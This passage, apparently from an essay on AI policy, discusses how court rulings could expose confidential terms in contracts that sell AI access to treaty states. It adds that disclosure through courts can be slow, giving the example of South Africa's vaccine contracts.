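The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and a Maltese or American judge could easily rule the other way. But it makes a confidentiality clause look less dependable than suppliers might assume. A company that sold AI access to 40 treaty states on the same terms would be relying on 40 legal systems to keep them secret, because one successful lawsuit could reveal the wording to the other 39 states.

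Disclosure through the courts might take a while. A South African court ordered the government to release its COVID-19 vaccine contracts about two and a half years after vaccinations began in February 2021, when most of the buying was over. An AI company can release several generations of models in that time, and by then a state that had given up its own frontier programme would have little left to bargain with. Such a state would be safer insisting on publication, or at least on an inspector, before it signs.
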